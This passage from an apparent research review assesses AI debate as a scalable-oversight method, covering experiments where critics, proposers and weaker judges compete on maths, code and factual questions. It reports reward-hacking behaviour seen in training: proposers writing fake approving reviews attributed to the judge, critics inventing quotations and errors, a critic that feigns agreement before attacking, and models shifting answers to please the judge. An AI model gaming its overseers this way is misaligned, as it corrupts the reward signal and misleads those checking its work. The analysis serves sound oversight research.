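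In these contests, no player gains by showing the judge a real error in someone else's answer. In one of El and Zou's examples, a trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, though the product description didn't mention the material. A rival pitch could win only by sounding more attractive, and inventing a better material would work as well as any other way of doing that.

The rival could act as a critic only if the rules let it read the pitch and reply before the customer chooses. It would need to earn a reward when its objection leads the customer to reject the pitch, and that rejection would have to count as a loss for the seller, or the seller would have no reason to drop the claim. The customer would also need the product description, or some other way to check the objection. Otherwise the critic could win just as easily by calling a true claim false. None of this requires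 truth labels, but someone has to design all of it, so rivalry alone does not satisfy the strong reading of "without explicit design". Kenton and colleagues' mathematics contest has most of these features, and they also trained a model without the critic for comparison.

The first example shows how effective the critic has to be. Suppose its objections cut the acceptance rate of polished errors from 90% to 60%, while unfair objections cut that of correct answers from 80% to 75%. Correct answers are then accepted more often, so training favours them. Twenty more rounds would raise accuracy from 21% at round 40 to about 96%. But if the critic lowers both rates by 20 points, polished errors are still accepted more often and accuracy keeps falling. To help here, the critic has to lower the acceptance rate of polished errors by at least 10 points more than that of correct answers.

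## Do debates help a judge when the debaters have not been trained to debate?

Researchers can use existing models, without further training, to test whether a critic's objections hurt wrong answers more than right ones. The models argue before a judge, and the researchers compare how often the verdict matches the ground truth with and without the argument. These experiments are a fairly easy test because the debaters have had no chance to learn the judge's weaknesses. A good result could still disappear once training leads debaters to find the judge's errors.

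### Evidence the judge can't see

Most of the early experiments used long passages from the QuALITY reading test. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that one-turn and two-turn debates between people did not help human judges answer hard questions. Michael and colleagues (2023) let the debaters read the passage but hid it from the judge, and found that debate worked better than consultancy. Khan and colleagues (2024) found the same with language models as debaters, and optimising the debaters for persuasiveness improved the results further.

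*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate didn't consistently beat having the judge answer the question alone. It could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them.

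Hiding the passage from the judge matters because debaters can then help just by quoting it. Suppose a question asks whether a sailor in a long story left his ship because of illness or a quarrel. A judge who hasn't read the story would be right half the time without help. One debater quotes a shouting match with the captain in chapter two, and the other quotes a doctor ordering the sailor ashore in chapter five. The judge now knows two facts about the story, and would probably do better on such questions even if neither debater answered the other. A judge with the story open could have found both passages. Elasky and colleagues argue that some of the gain in the earlier results probably came from finding evidence rather than testing it.

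Finding evidence is still useful. Someone who has to approve a million lines of code could open any of them but will read very few, so a debater who points to the right line helps in the same way as one who quotes a passage the judge can't see. But the judge has to be able to trust the quotations. In some of the QuALITY experiments, debaters could cite quotes that a program or person had verified. This is close to Milgrom and Roberts's setting, where parties can withhold evidence but can't invent it.

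Whether debate appears to help also depends on the baseline it is compared with. In the usual form of consultancy, researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge can get 50% of answers right just by believing every consultant. In open consultancy, the consultant argues for its own answer. If that answer is right 74% of the time, the same judge gets 74% right, which makes open consultancy a much harder baseline for debate to beat.

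There is still a case for assigned consultancy, the easier baseline. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* explains that a valid experiment needs questions on which a lone consultant arguing for the wrong answer can often fool the judge, because the danger is an expert that exploits the judge's ignorance. Assigned consultancy tests whether debate protects the judge from a model that isn't trying to be right, while open consultancy tests whether debate improves on a model that is.

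### Five pairs of models

Elasky and colleagues used open consultancy and withheld no information. A stronger model wrote a solution, and the same model, acting as critic, read it and decided whether to agree. Solver and critic then made two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model from the same developer judged whether the solution was correct. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, which require working out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. A program can check the answers to both, so the researchers could score the judge.

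They scored it with macro-F1, which is the average of F1 for correct answers and F1 for wrong answers. With the same counts as in the Matthews formula, the first is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN) and the second is 2TN/(2TN + FP + FN). If 60 of 100 answers are correct, a judge that accepts them all is 60% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.375, because it never catches a wrong answer.

| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change in macro-F1, debate against consultancy |
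|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% | 65% | +14.0 points (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% | 13% | +14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% | 29% | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% | 59% | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% | 52% | −0.2 points (not significant) |

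A coin-flipping judge would score about 0.5 in the example above, so a judge can raise its macro-F1 by agreeing less often. Debate seems to have done more than that. In the three pairings where it helped, the judge's acceptance of wrong answers fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while its rate of rejecting correct answers hardly changed. A judge that only agreed less often would also have rejected more correct answers. Opus 4.5 was a partial exception, since its largest change was accepting more correct answers. Accepted wrong answers are the right errors to reduce for training, because a proposer learns to exploit them.

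The gain on the first pairing depends heavily on how the prompt is worded. The simpler prompt barely changed the debate score but raised the consultancy score, which halved the gap between them. Extra computing doesn't explain the gain on code, because adding a second independent consultant did not close the gap there.

### When the critic is worth listening to

Elasky and colleagues looked for a difference between the three successes and the two failures. Every debater in the study was better at checking solutions than at writing them, as models usually are, so that advantage is not enough to make debate help. Models that solved 60–74% of the problems classified 76–91% of solutions correctly, including in the pairings where debate did nothing.

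The results did line up with the critic's advantage over the judge. In the three successful pairings, the critic was clearly better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge was when it saw only the solution. The critic's advantage was 0.7 points for Qwen3-4B and slightly negative for gpt-oss-20B, so these critics had little or nothing to add to the judge's own assessment.

Elasky and colleagues add the condition that the judge has to check what the critic says. They reviewed transcripts and counted how many of the judge's correct verdicts showed signs that it had worked something out for itself, such as by running a counterexample through the code.

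| Judge | Checked for itself, consultancy | Checked for itself, debate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.5 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 67% | 53% |

The two judges that did not benefit from having a critic checked less when one was present. They tended to summarise the critic's objection as if it were evidence.

It isn't clear that the judge's checking made any difference here. In the three successful pairings, the judge's score with a critic present was within three points of the critic's own. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge alone, and the judge's score stayed about the same. So in all five cases the judge ended up roughly as good as the critic, which would also happen if it copied the critic's opinion and checked nothing. Checking would matter a lot if the critic were trying to mislead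 the judge, but this critic had no reason to, because it could agree with the proposer and both could win. The experiment therefore shows that a second opinion from a stronger model helps when it is better than the judge's own, but it doesn't show whether a critic rewarded for rejections would be as useful.

Five pairings is also a very small sample. A measure unrelated to the outcome would rank the three successes above the two failures by chance one time in ten, and Elasky and colleagues considered several measures. Both conditions failed to hold in the same two pairings, so the data can't show which one matters. The successful pairings were also the most capable. Elasky and colleagues present the critic's advantage as a hypothesis that their data support, and recommend measuring it on the intended questions before relying on debate. This takes little effort if some questions with known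 answers are available.

Rebuttals added little. In the successful pairings, a judge that saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement gave the same verdict as in the full debate 94–99% of the time. For labelling answers, a single critique is nearly as good as a debate and takes less compute. In theory, each extra round lets the judge settle harder questions, but that gain comes from splitting a long argument into parts that the judge can check, and these judges could already read the whole solution. Extra rounds might still be useful during training, which Elasky and colleagues didn't test.

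### People and models as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study that compares human and model judges on the same debates. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten areas of science and technology. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false one is that the government paid for exploratory research into such flights and gave up when they proved unworkable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. The study was led from the University of Buenos Aires and accepted at NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference.

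The study included 507 people across five experiments. In the main experiment, 92 people chose the statement they believed, read the debate and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen people switched from the wrong statement to the right one, and four switched from right to wrong.

Consultancy made people more confident without making them more accurate. In a separate group of 80 people, a single copy of the model argued for one statement, true or false, and answered questions. Sixteen people switched to the right answer and eighteen to the wrong one, so accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, compared with 58 to 68 after debate. People evidently changed their minds readily in both settings, but only debate moved them toward the right answer overall.

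The headline rise of sixteen points probably overstates the effect. Guessing would be right half the time, so the debate group started below chance, and its accuracy of 57.6% after the debate isn't reliably above chance with only 92 people. Two other groups read the same kind of debate before a group discussion. One rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and the other from 50.5% to 54.3%, but neither rise was significant after correction for multiple tests. Pooling all three groups, more than 300 people, gives a smaller rise, from about 48% to about 59%, which is unlikely to be luck.

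It also gives a rough idea of the incentive such judges would provide. If a debater earned a point whenever the reader chose its statement, defending the truth would earn about 0.59 points per debate and defending the falsehood about 0.41. The same model wrote both sides under the same word limit, so this is fairly direct evidence that the truth has an advantage with human judges. The advantage is modest, and a debater somewhat better at arguing for falsehoods than for truths could cancel it out.

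Combining judges helps a little. Carro and colleagues grouped the readers into threes afterwards and took the majority vote, which was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. The figure after the debate is close to the 63% expected from three independent judges who are each right 59% of the time. Weighting the votes by confidence raised accuracy after the debate to 65.3%. Letting people confer did not help, as accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

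Model judges that read the debates showed no consistent improvement.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

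The human and model judges started with very different knowledge, although the paper's title makes this sound like a difference between people and machines. The models had probably seen most of these facts in training, so the debate gave them little new information, and five of the six were still far more accurate than the people after it. Carro and colleagues give much the same explanation, that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. People reading about unfamiliar technology are in nearly the same position as a judge who can't see the passage, so on this view the human result is another case of the hidden-evidence effect.

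Missing information doesn't explain Gemma's result, because Gemma had known many of the answers. It lost 25 points and ended at about the level of guessing. A judge this weak apparently can't hold on to a correct belief when a much stronger model argues against it. Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the gap in ability between debater and judge is neither too small nor too large, and that Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close to the debaters. But GPT-5.2 is newer and stronger than Claude Sonnet 4, and it improved, so closeness can't be the full explanation.

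To make the comparison fairer, the researchers also instructed model judges to hold a general belief, such as that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Judges given a false belief were almost always wrong at first, which left plenty of room for debate to correct them. Debate raised their accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but lowered it from 16.7% to 5.6% for GPT-5.2 and from 13.1% to 8.1% for Claude Sonnet 4. These figures are hard to interpret because the instructions told the judge both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise it for sufficiently strong reasons. A judge that kept the false belief may just have been following the first instruction, which a person with a false belief hasn't been given.

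For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited judges who already held mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. Carro and colleagues report that human judges gained less in that study than in their own, though the judges in that study also started with higher accuracy.

Carro and colleagues put three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on a panel of judges, gave some a true belief and some a false one, and had them discuss each debate. Requiring a consensus lowered the panel's accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Without that requirement, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for a lone judge with the wrong answer. In panels of different models, lone judges gave up wrong answers more often than right ones. Since every belief came from a prompt, this is weak evidence about persuasion, but it suggests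 that adding copies of the same judge is a poor way to fix its errors.

All the human results come from short debates about simple facts. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts in each field verify them. The statements were difficult because they required knowledge rather than a long chain of reasoning, so the obfuscated arguments of the physics debates couldn't have arisen here.

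### Is it harder to argue for what you don't believe?

In all of these experiments, the "liar" is the debater with the wrong answer, even if the model believes that answer. Irving and colleagues' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie could also be about belief, since a model may argue less well for something it thinks is false. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, using questions with no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas.

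They asked four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) 300 such questions, five times each, and took each model's most common reply as its belief. They then reworded the questions to see whether the beliefs held, and discarded every question on which any model wavered, which left 145. The models debated one another on these questions, each taking both sides in turn, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the winners. The researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players by whom they beat. All four models had higher ratings when they defended their own beliefs.

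Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying is harder, but a simpler explanation is that the judge may already favor the side the debaters believe. The judge picked the same side of a given question about 84% of the time, whichever models were debating and however they argued. Suppose the judge and all four debaters think that a person should keep a certain promise. Whoever argues for keeping it will usually win, so every model will look more persuasive when it is sincere, even if sincerity doesn't improve its arguments. A better test would compare a debater that believes its case with one that doesn't, keeping the side and the opponent the same.

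Their other main finding fits this explanation better than their own. GPT-5-chat compared pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, one for the model's belief and one against it, without being told which was which. For all four models, it rated the arguments against the model's belief as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also tended to contain more evidence and engage more with the opponent. The researchers suggest that lying may take more effort and so produce more elaborate arguments, as it can in people, though they doubt how far the comparison applies to AI. The less popular side of a dilemma may also need more arguing. Either way, the sides with the better-rated arguments were not the ones that won, which suggests that the judge relied largely on its prior view.

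So this study gives little evidence that models are bad at arguing insincerely, and some evidence that they are good at it. It has no ground truth, so it can't show whether insincere arguments would lead a judge to false answers. The human results are better evidence for the original claim, because in them the true statement had the advantage.

The models also adapted to the judge before the debate began. When the researchers described a judge whose views conflicted with a model's own and asked the model to choose a side to defend, it often switched to the judge's side. It rarely switched when they gave no description. The models had not been trained to debate, so this tendency did not come from debate training. In a game where the proposer chooses its own answer, training would strengthen it whenever the judge's opinion was easier to predict than the truth.

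When the debaters took turns instead of speaking at the same time, the judge favoured the second speaker in five of the six match-ups between models. In the Google DeepMind mathematics contest, the critic always speaks after the proposer, so a judge with the same bias would reject too many solutions, including correct ones.

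## What happens when models are trained to win debates?

Nobody had rewarded the debaters in those experiments for winning. Training does, so a critic that helped beforehand could become useless or harmful.

In 2023, Radhakrishnan trained models at Anthropic to debate reading questions from QuALITY, but the judge's accuracy did not rise significantly. Arnesen, Rein and Michael had more success with the same questions in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). One copy of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model defended the correct answer, and another defended the most tempting wrong one. Both copies could read the story, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted. For each speech, the researchers estimated how confident the judge would be in that side at the end of the debate. They compared pairs of speeches for the same side and trained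 the model to prefer the one with the higher estimate, using a variant of direct preference optimisation.

Training models to win debates raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points. Training a consultant to persuade the same judge produced no similar trend. However, most of debate's advantage over ordinary consultancy disappeared when the judge read one-sided speeches for both answers together, so much of the benefit probably came from seeing both cases rather than from the debaters' replies to each other. The researchers also assigned the answers that the models defended, so the experiment could not show whether training leads a model to choose true ones.

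### A proposer that chooses its own answer

In the Google DeepMind mathematics experiment, the proposer chose its own answer. Kenton and colleagues trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash and used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. Half were used for training and half for testing accuracy. The judge could solve about 67% of the test problems on its own. The trained model's accuracy started slightly below that level and soon exceeded it.

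For each contest, the training algorithm picks one turn at random. It generates everything before that turn once, then samples several versions of the turn and continues each one to a verdict. If the turn is the solution, training favours the versions that did best after the critic criticised them. If the turn is the critique, training favours the versions that took the most votes away from the proposer.

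| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone (RLAIF) | 72.6% | 3 |
| Judge after a critique (debate) | 74.7% | 4 |
| Answer key (RLVR) | 77.3% | 1 |

RLVR gives a rough idea of the best result a perfect judge could produce. Debate recovered this share of the gap between it and the judge alone:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%.

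The 45% is a rough estimate. The researchers ran RLVR only once, and the 95% interval for its peak extends down to 75.85%. If the true peak were that low, debate would have recovered about two thirds of the gap. The two-point gain is small. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but they call such figures overconfident because the calculation treats several solutions to the same problem as independent.

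They consider the results after the peak more important because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, as often happens when a model trains against a fixed judge. The proposer learned to write comments approving its own solution and attribute them to the judge or the critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's replies shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

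In one problem, a boss puts letters 1 to 9 on a pile in order during the day, and a secretary types from the top of the pile whenever there is time. Letter 8 is done by lunch, and the task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The proposer answered 128, assuming that letter 9 is always typed first after lunch. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary might have typed letter 9 before lunch or might receive it later in the afternoon. The proposer followed its solution with imaginary reviews in which the critic "can't find flaws" and the judge finds everything easy to follow, and the real judge accepted the wrong answer.

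With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak and the judge's verdicts kept tracking the truth for much longer. The proposer still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed, but it didn't develop the baseline's other tricks.

Slower training may explain some of the difference. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate to keep the two players stable, and only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. Both changes would delay judge hacking even if the critic had no effect. They don't easily explain the higher peak, though. A baseline trained at the same reduced rate would help separate the effect of slower training from that of the critic.

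Kenton and colleagues also checked whether the players had stabilised or were cycling, as in matching pennies. They matched each version of the proposer with critics from slightly earlier and later in the same run, 5% of training apart. For about the first 40% of training, later proposers tended to beat a given critic more often than earlier ones. Critics improved in the same way for roughly the first quarter. After that, neither player improved consistently, and there was no clear cycling. Comparing versions so close together could miss a slow cycle, but a large one would probably have changed accuracy, which stayed level.

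### What the critic learned

The default prompt told the critic to be an "Honest Broker" that confirms correct solutions and reports only errors that change the answer. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, when it behaved the same way as a critic prompted to make the strongest case against the solution. Training rewarded the critic only for rejections, and this overrode the instruction to be honest.

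Some of the critic's attacks were sound. In one problem, the proposer had to find the smallest value of an expression in three positive numbers, and it used a boundary value that no three positive numbers can produce. The critic pointed this out in fewer than 100 words, and the judge checked the algebra and rejected the solution. On another problem, the critic invented a contradiction in how a correct solution handled a special case. The judge worked through the case and dismissed the objection. The critic also learned to complain about the wording of questions, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. This sometimes won it a few votes but rarely a majority.

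The judge did this well only because the critiques were short. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every contest, because the judge tended to favour length. Kenton and colleagues report in their blog post that accuracy collapsed in these runs. They fixed this with the word cap, which did not limit the critic's private reasoning. The four debate runs all used a cap and gave similar results. At the loosest cap, 150 words, the critic turned to bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the contest, though accuracy held up.

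The critic also has the advantage of moving last. It can read the solution before choosing an attack, while the proposer has to write something that will survive any attack. Kenton and colleagues partly welcome this, because it forces the proposer to be overwhelmingly convincing. But they worry that a limit strict enough to prevent bluffing also prevents the critic from explaining a subtle error. They expect debate training to lead to judge hacking unless someone restricts the players.

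This is the clearest evidence so far against the strong reading of "without explicit design". The runs without a word limit failed even though they had fixed roles and a carefully worded judge prompt. With the limit, the researchers didn't have to reward truth directly, but they did have to notice that the critic was winning too often and find a rule that stopped it.

### A weaker judge and an extra reply

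Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, so that it was unlikely to solve the problems by itself. They then compared training with no critic, with a critic, and with a critic followed by a reply from the proposer. Each extra turn kept the judge's verdicts accurate for longer and made the proposer more accurate. Proposers trained with the weakened judge and a reply reached nearly the same accuracy as those trained with the normal judge and a critic alone. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, adding the reply made no difference.

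The critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely accused the proposer of misreading the question. In its replies, the proposer used capital letters and accused the critic of dishonesty. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it saw the proposer's reply. In one contest, the critic told the judge to examine a derivative closely without naming any error. The proposer answered that the derivative was standard and correct, and the judge accepted the solution, which was correct.

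In Irving and colleagues' theory, extra rounds help by splitting up a long argument. Here, the reply helped mostly by countering the critic's bluff, so it may not help much when the critic's objection is honest but hard to follow.

### Instructions to mislead

In another set of runs, the prompt told the proposer to write a convincing solution with a wrong final answer. At first it did so, though some of its solutions gave the instruction away with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training then brought accuracy back to roughly its usual peak, and the proposer's solutions became indistinguishable from those of a proposer with the normal prompt. Kenton and colleagues argue that ignoring the instruction and solving the problem was the easier way to win.

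Accuracy also recovered without a critic, so overriding the instruction didn't depend on the critic. The critic mattered later, when the proposer without one began to hack the judge. The researchers also instructed both players to mislead the weakened judge. The critic kept claiming arithmetic errors that didn't exist, and the judge kept believing those claims, but the proposer's peak accuracy was about the same as in debate with normal prompts.

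Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a prompt is a mild form of misalignment. A model that had learned to deceive through earlier training might be much harder to change. In these runs the reward overrode the prompt, just as it overrode the honest-broker prompt's instruction to be honest. Training pushed both players towards whatever won, which meant correct solutions for the proposer and frequent bluffing for the critic.

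### A critic that knows the answer

To find out what was limiting the critic, Kenton and colleagues trained it with the answer key on solutions from a fixed model. A version rewarded for classifying solutions correctly learned to do so reasonably well, while a version rewarded when the judge reached the correct verdict improved only slowly. The two scores aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that recognising a wrong answer was easier than convincing the judge that it was wrong.

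The judge may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or too unlikely to change its initial verdict. The rules also made the critic's job harder, because the judge had to rule on the final answer, and flawed reasoning can still lead to a correct one. Even after the critic exposed a flaw, the judge might have had to solve the whole problem, which is much harder than checking a single step. This removes part of the advantage that the halving argument gives a weak judge.

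### When accuracy rises and verdicts get worse

In a smaller experiment with similar rules, which Kenton and colleagues contrast with their own, the judge did much worse. The policy was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the judge was a weaker 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and the questions came from MATH, a widely used set of competition problems. The proposer became more accurate, and its final accuracy was between those reached by training without a critic and by RLVR. But the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution harshly, often as incomplete or short of a proof.

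In one version, the proposer could reply and the critic then had the last word. This critic learned to say in its first turn that the solution seemed correct, then attack it in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. An extra round doesn't necessarily help, and who speaks last may matter a lot. The proposer spoke last in Kenton and colleagues' three-turn version. The Qwen researchers suggest having both players make their final statements simultaneously, or penalising the critic when the proposer shows that an objection is spurious. It isn't clear whether such changes would make the protocol reliable or just lead the critic to a different trick.

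The gain in accuracy is weak evidence because the plotted results come from a single random seed. Kenton and colleagues also point out that the Qwen model could already solve most of these problems before training. They think the researchers therefore limited its reasoning to 768 tokens to leave more room for improvement. When the judge was the same model as the debaters, the training methods gave similar accuracy, and the judge's rejection of correct solutions rose more slowly.

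### Does the critic have to be trained too?

Kenton and colleagues conclude that training the critic together with the proposer is essential. In preliminary runs with a fixed critic, the proposer did no better than with no critic, and sometimes worse. They give no figures for these runs, so the strength of this evidence is hard to judge.

The research group Arcadia Alignment got a different result in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (Gould and colleagues, 2026), without updating any weights. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. This took about 52,500 calls to the model per question and cost around $500. The judge, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, read the arguments about each solution and estimated the probability that the solution was correct.

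The group then simulated different amounts of training by changing how strongly each player favoured its most successful options. Suppose *N* options are ranked from worst (1) to best (*N*) for the player. If the player draws *n* of them at random, with repeats allowed, and keeps the best, the option ranked *r* has this chance of selection:

(*r*/*N*)^*n* − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)^*n*.

The first term is the chance that none of the draws beats option *r*, and the second is the chance that all of them are worse than *r*. With *N* = 50 and *n* = 10, the best option's chance of being chosen rises from 2% to about 18%. The researchers applied this first to the critiques, where the best critique is the one that most lowers the judge's estimate. This gave each solution a score after criticism, which they used to choose among the solutions. They could therefore strengthen either player separately.

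They tested 28 questions in coding, ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and formal proofs in the language Lean, choosing ones that Sonnet solved on 5–60% of attempts. On coding, selecting solutions by the judge's approval alone made them less accurate. Adding a critic reversed this, and a rebuttal helped further. On the puzzles, selection without a critic raised accuracy by about 20 points, and a rebuttal raised it more. On the proofs, a critic reduced judge hacking, but a rebuttal made the proposer less accurate. Giving the proposer more time to think worked better than debate on the proofs.

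Strengthening the critic made almost no difference to the proposer's accuracy in any of the three areas. The group calls this inconclusive because its method can't detect small gains. Favouring the most damaging critiques puts more weight on fewer samples, so the estimates become noisier where an effect would be largest. The effect also varied between questions. Stronger critics helped on five of the ten coding questions, where they were better at finding an input that made the program fail. On another question, even the strongest critics couldn't find such an input, and strengthening the critic reduced accuracy.

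In the group's example of a successful attack, the critic's arithmetic is wrong. The problem asks for the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point in a network, and the proposer had guessed a formula. For a centre with two neighbours, the formula gives 6. The correct value is 5, because the walk takes one step to the first neighbour, one step back, and on average three more to reach the other. A weak critic calculated 6, said the formula happened to match, and left the judge's estimate at 0.59. A strong critic calculated 4, declared the formula wrong, and lowered the estimate to zero. The strong critic was right that the formula fails on this input, but it persuaded the judge with a false calculation. Favouring the critiques that most lower the judge's estimate rewards a lucky error like this as much as a correct calculation.

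A follow-up analysis in the comments found that most of the benefit of extra critiques came from averaging the judge's estimates over many ordinary critiques, which gives a steadier score for each solution. Picking out the most damaging critiques added little, except on coding with rebuttals. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from having several reviews, and little from competition between the players.

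The two groups may have reached different results because they used different prompts. Arcadia Alignment instructed its critic only to argue against the solution and never to concede. Kenton and colleagues' default critic often conceded until it was trained not to. If their fixed critics used a prompt like the default critic's, training may mainly have made the critic more aggressive, which Arcadia Alignment did with a sentence in the prompt.

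The amount of optimisation also differed. Arcadia Alignment could only choose among 50 solutions that Sonnet would have written anyway, whereas reinforcement learning can make a trick common even if the starting model almost never uses it. Such tricks also seem to transfer easily between questions. Kenton and colleagues found that models trained with RLVR earned much more reward on the training problems than on new ones, while the gap was small when a model was the judge. Training on only a fifth of the problems widened this contrast. They suggest that a trick that fools the judge works on almost any problem, while mathematical skills are more specific. A proposer trained for long enough could therefore learn what a fixed critic overlooks. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method can't detect this because it optimises each question separately.

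To save money, Arcadia Alignment ran its critics without private reasoning. They often listed several false flaws before a real one, and by then the judge was less likely to believe them. Optimisation might have helped a trained critic more if it could have reasoned first. The judge also answered with a single word, but letting it reason made little difference when the group tried this on the coding questions.

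The two results are probably compatible, because an aggressive, fixed critic may be enough under light optimisation but fail under heavy optimisation. Researchers could test this by training a proposer at full length against a frozen copy of the starting model that is forbidden to concede, then comparing the result with a proposer whose critic is also trained. Until then, "essential" is too strong a conclusion from the published evidence, and Arcadia Alignment's null result is not a good reason to leave the critic untrained in a long training run.

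### Does a dishonest critic matter?

If developers discard the critic after training, its dishonesty matters only through its effect on the proposer. A critic can lie constantly while correct answers still receive more reward than wrong ones, which apparently happened in the Qwen experiment.

But that gap in reward has to be large enough to detect. The table below uses invented acceptance rates and assumes the judge votes eight times on each solution. The last column gives the number of correct and wrong solutions needed for the expected difference in reward to reach twice its standard error, ignoring every other difference between solutions.

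| Judge accepts correct answers | Judge accepts wrong answers | Solutions of each kind needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 1 |
| 40% | 20% | 5 |
| 5% | 4% | about 430 |

In the second row, the judge rejects most correct answers, but training can still work. In the third, the critic wins almost every time, so training gets very little signal and may respond mainly to noise or to features unrelated to truth. This could be why accuracy collapsed without word limits. If bluffing works better against correct answers than against wrong ones, for example because correct solutions are longer and harder to explain, the proposer learns to avoid correct answers.

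The proposer and the critic share the same weights in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, so the model they would deploy also learned to invent quotations and errors. They say their main reason for using debate is to stop bad habits learned from faulty rewards from spreading to the rest of a model's behaviour. Rewarding the same model for successful bluffs seems to create that risk. The different prompts may keep the two roles apart, but measuring accuracy on mathematics problems can't establish that, and Kenton and colleagues leave the effect on deception to future work. Separate weights would remove much of this risk but require twice the memory.

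So the proposer's answers can improve even if the critic is dishonest, at least in mathematics. I would still treat the dishonesty as a warning, because whenever a bluff works, the judge has made an error that could later weaken the proposer's incentive to be right. The concern is greater for essays or research plans, where the judge has no calculation to check and may find a spurious objection much harder to dismiss.

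The table below compares the experiments, including the rules that each one relied on.

| Experiment | Setup | What improved | What worsened | Design choices it relied on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arnesen and colleagues | Trained Llama debaters; GPT-4-Turbo judge that couldn't see the story | Judge accuracy, by 4 points | No decline reported | Assigned answers; quotations from the story; judge fine-tuned on human verdicts |
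| Kenton and colleagues, normal judge | Gemini policy in both roles; frozen, weaker judge | Peak proposer accuracy, from 72.6% to 74.7%, with no later collapse | Critic bluffed and stopped conceding | Word limit; lower learning rate; critic trained with the proposer |
| Kenton and colleagues, weakened judge | Same policy; judge without reasoning | Proposer accuracy and verdicts, with each extra turn | Both players used more aggressive rhetoric | Word limit; final reply for the proposer |
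| The Qwen experiment | Qwen policy in both roles; weaker Llama judge | Proposer accuracy | Judge rejected more correct solutions | Limited reasoning; fixed roles, with the critic speaking last |
| Arcadia Alignment | Best-of-N selection on 28 questions; no training | Proposer accuracy in most cases, from adding a critic | Accuracy on Lean proofs, from adding a rebuttal | Critic forbidden to concede; questions of medium difficulty |

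## Does a critic work better when its claims can be checked?

When only a judge's opinion sets the reward, a critic can win by inventing an error. If a test run or a fact lookup decides the contest instead, a false objection earns nothing, so the critic has to find a real error unless the check is faulty.

Such a check puts some ground truth into the reward, so these setups don't qualify as "without explicit design", even on the weak reading. They still help answer the question, because researchers can run the same check with and without a critic and see what competition adds.

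### One claim, one lookup

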